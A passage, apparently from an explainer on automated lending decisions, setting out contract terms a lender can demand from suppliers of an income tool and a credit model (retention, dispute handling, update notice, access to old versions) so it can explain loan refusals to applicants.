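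A lender signing contracts before December 2027 can already ask for most of this. For the income tool, it could require the supplier to report how many of the applicant's named employers the tool found, to keep each answer for as long as the lender must keep its own records, and to investigate a disputed figure within the month that the GDPR normally allows for a reply. For the model, it could require notice before any update and access to the old version so that it can rerun decisions. If a supplier won't agree, the lender still owes the applicant an explanation, so it may have to choose a different supplier or leave these loan refusals to its staff.
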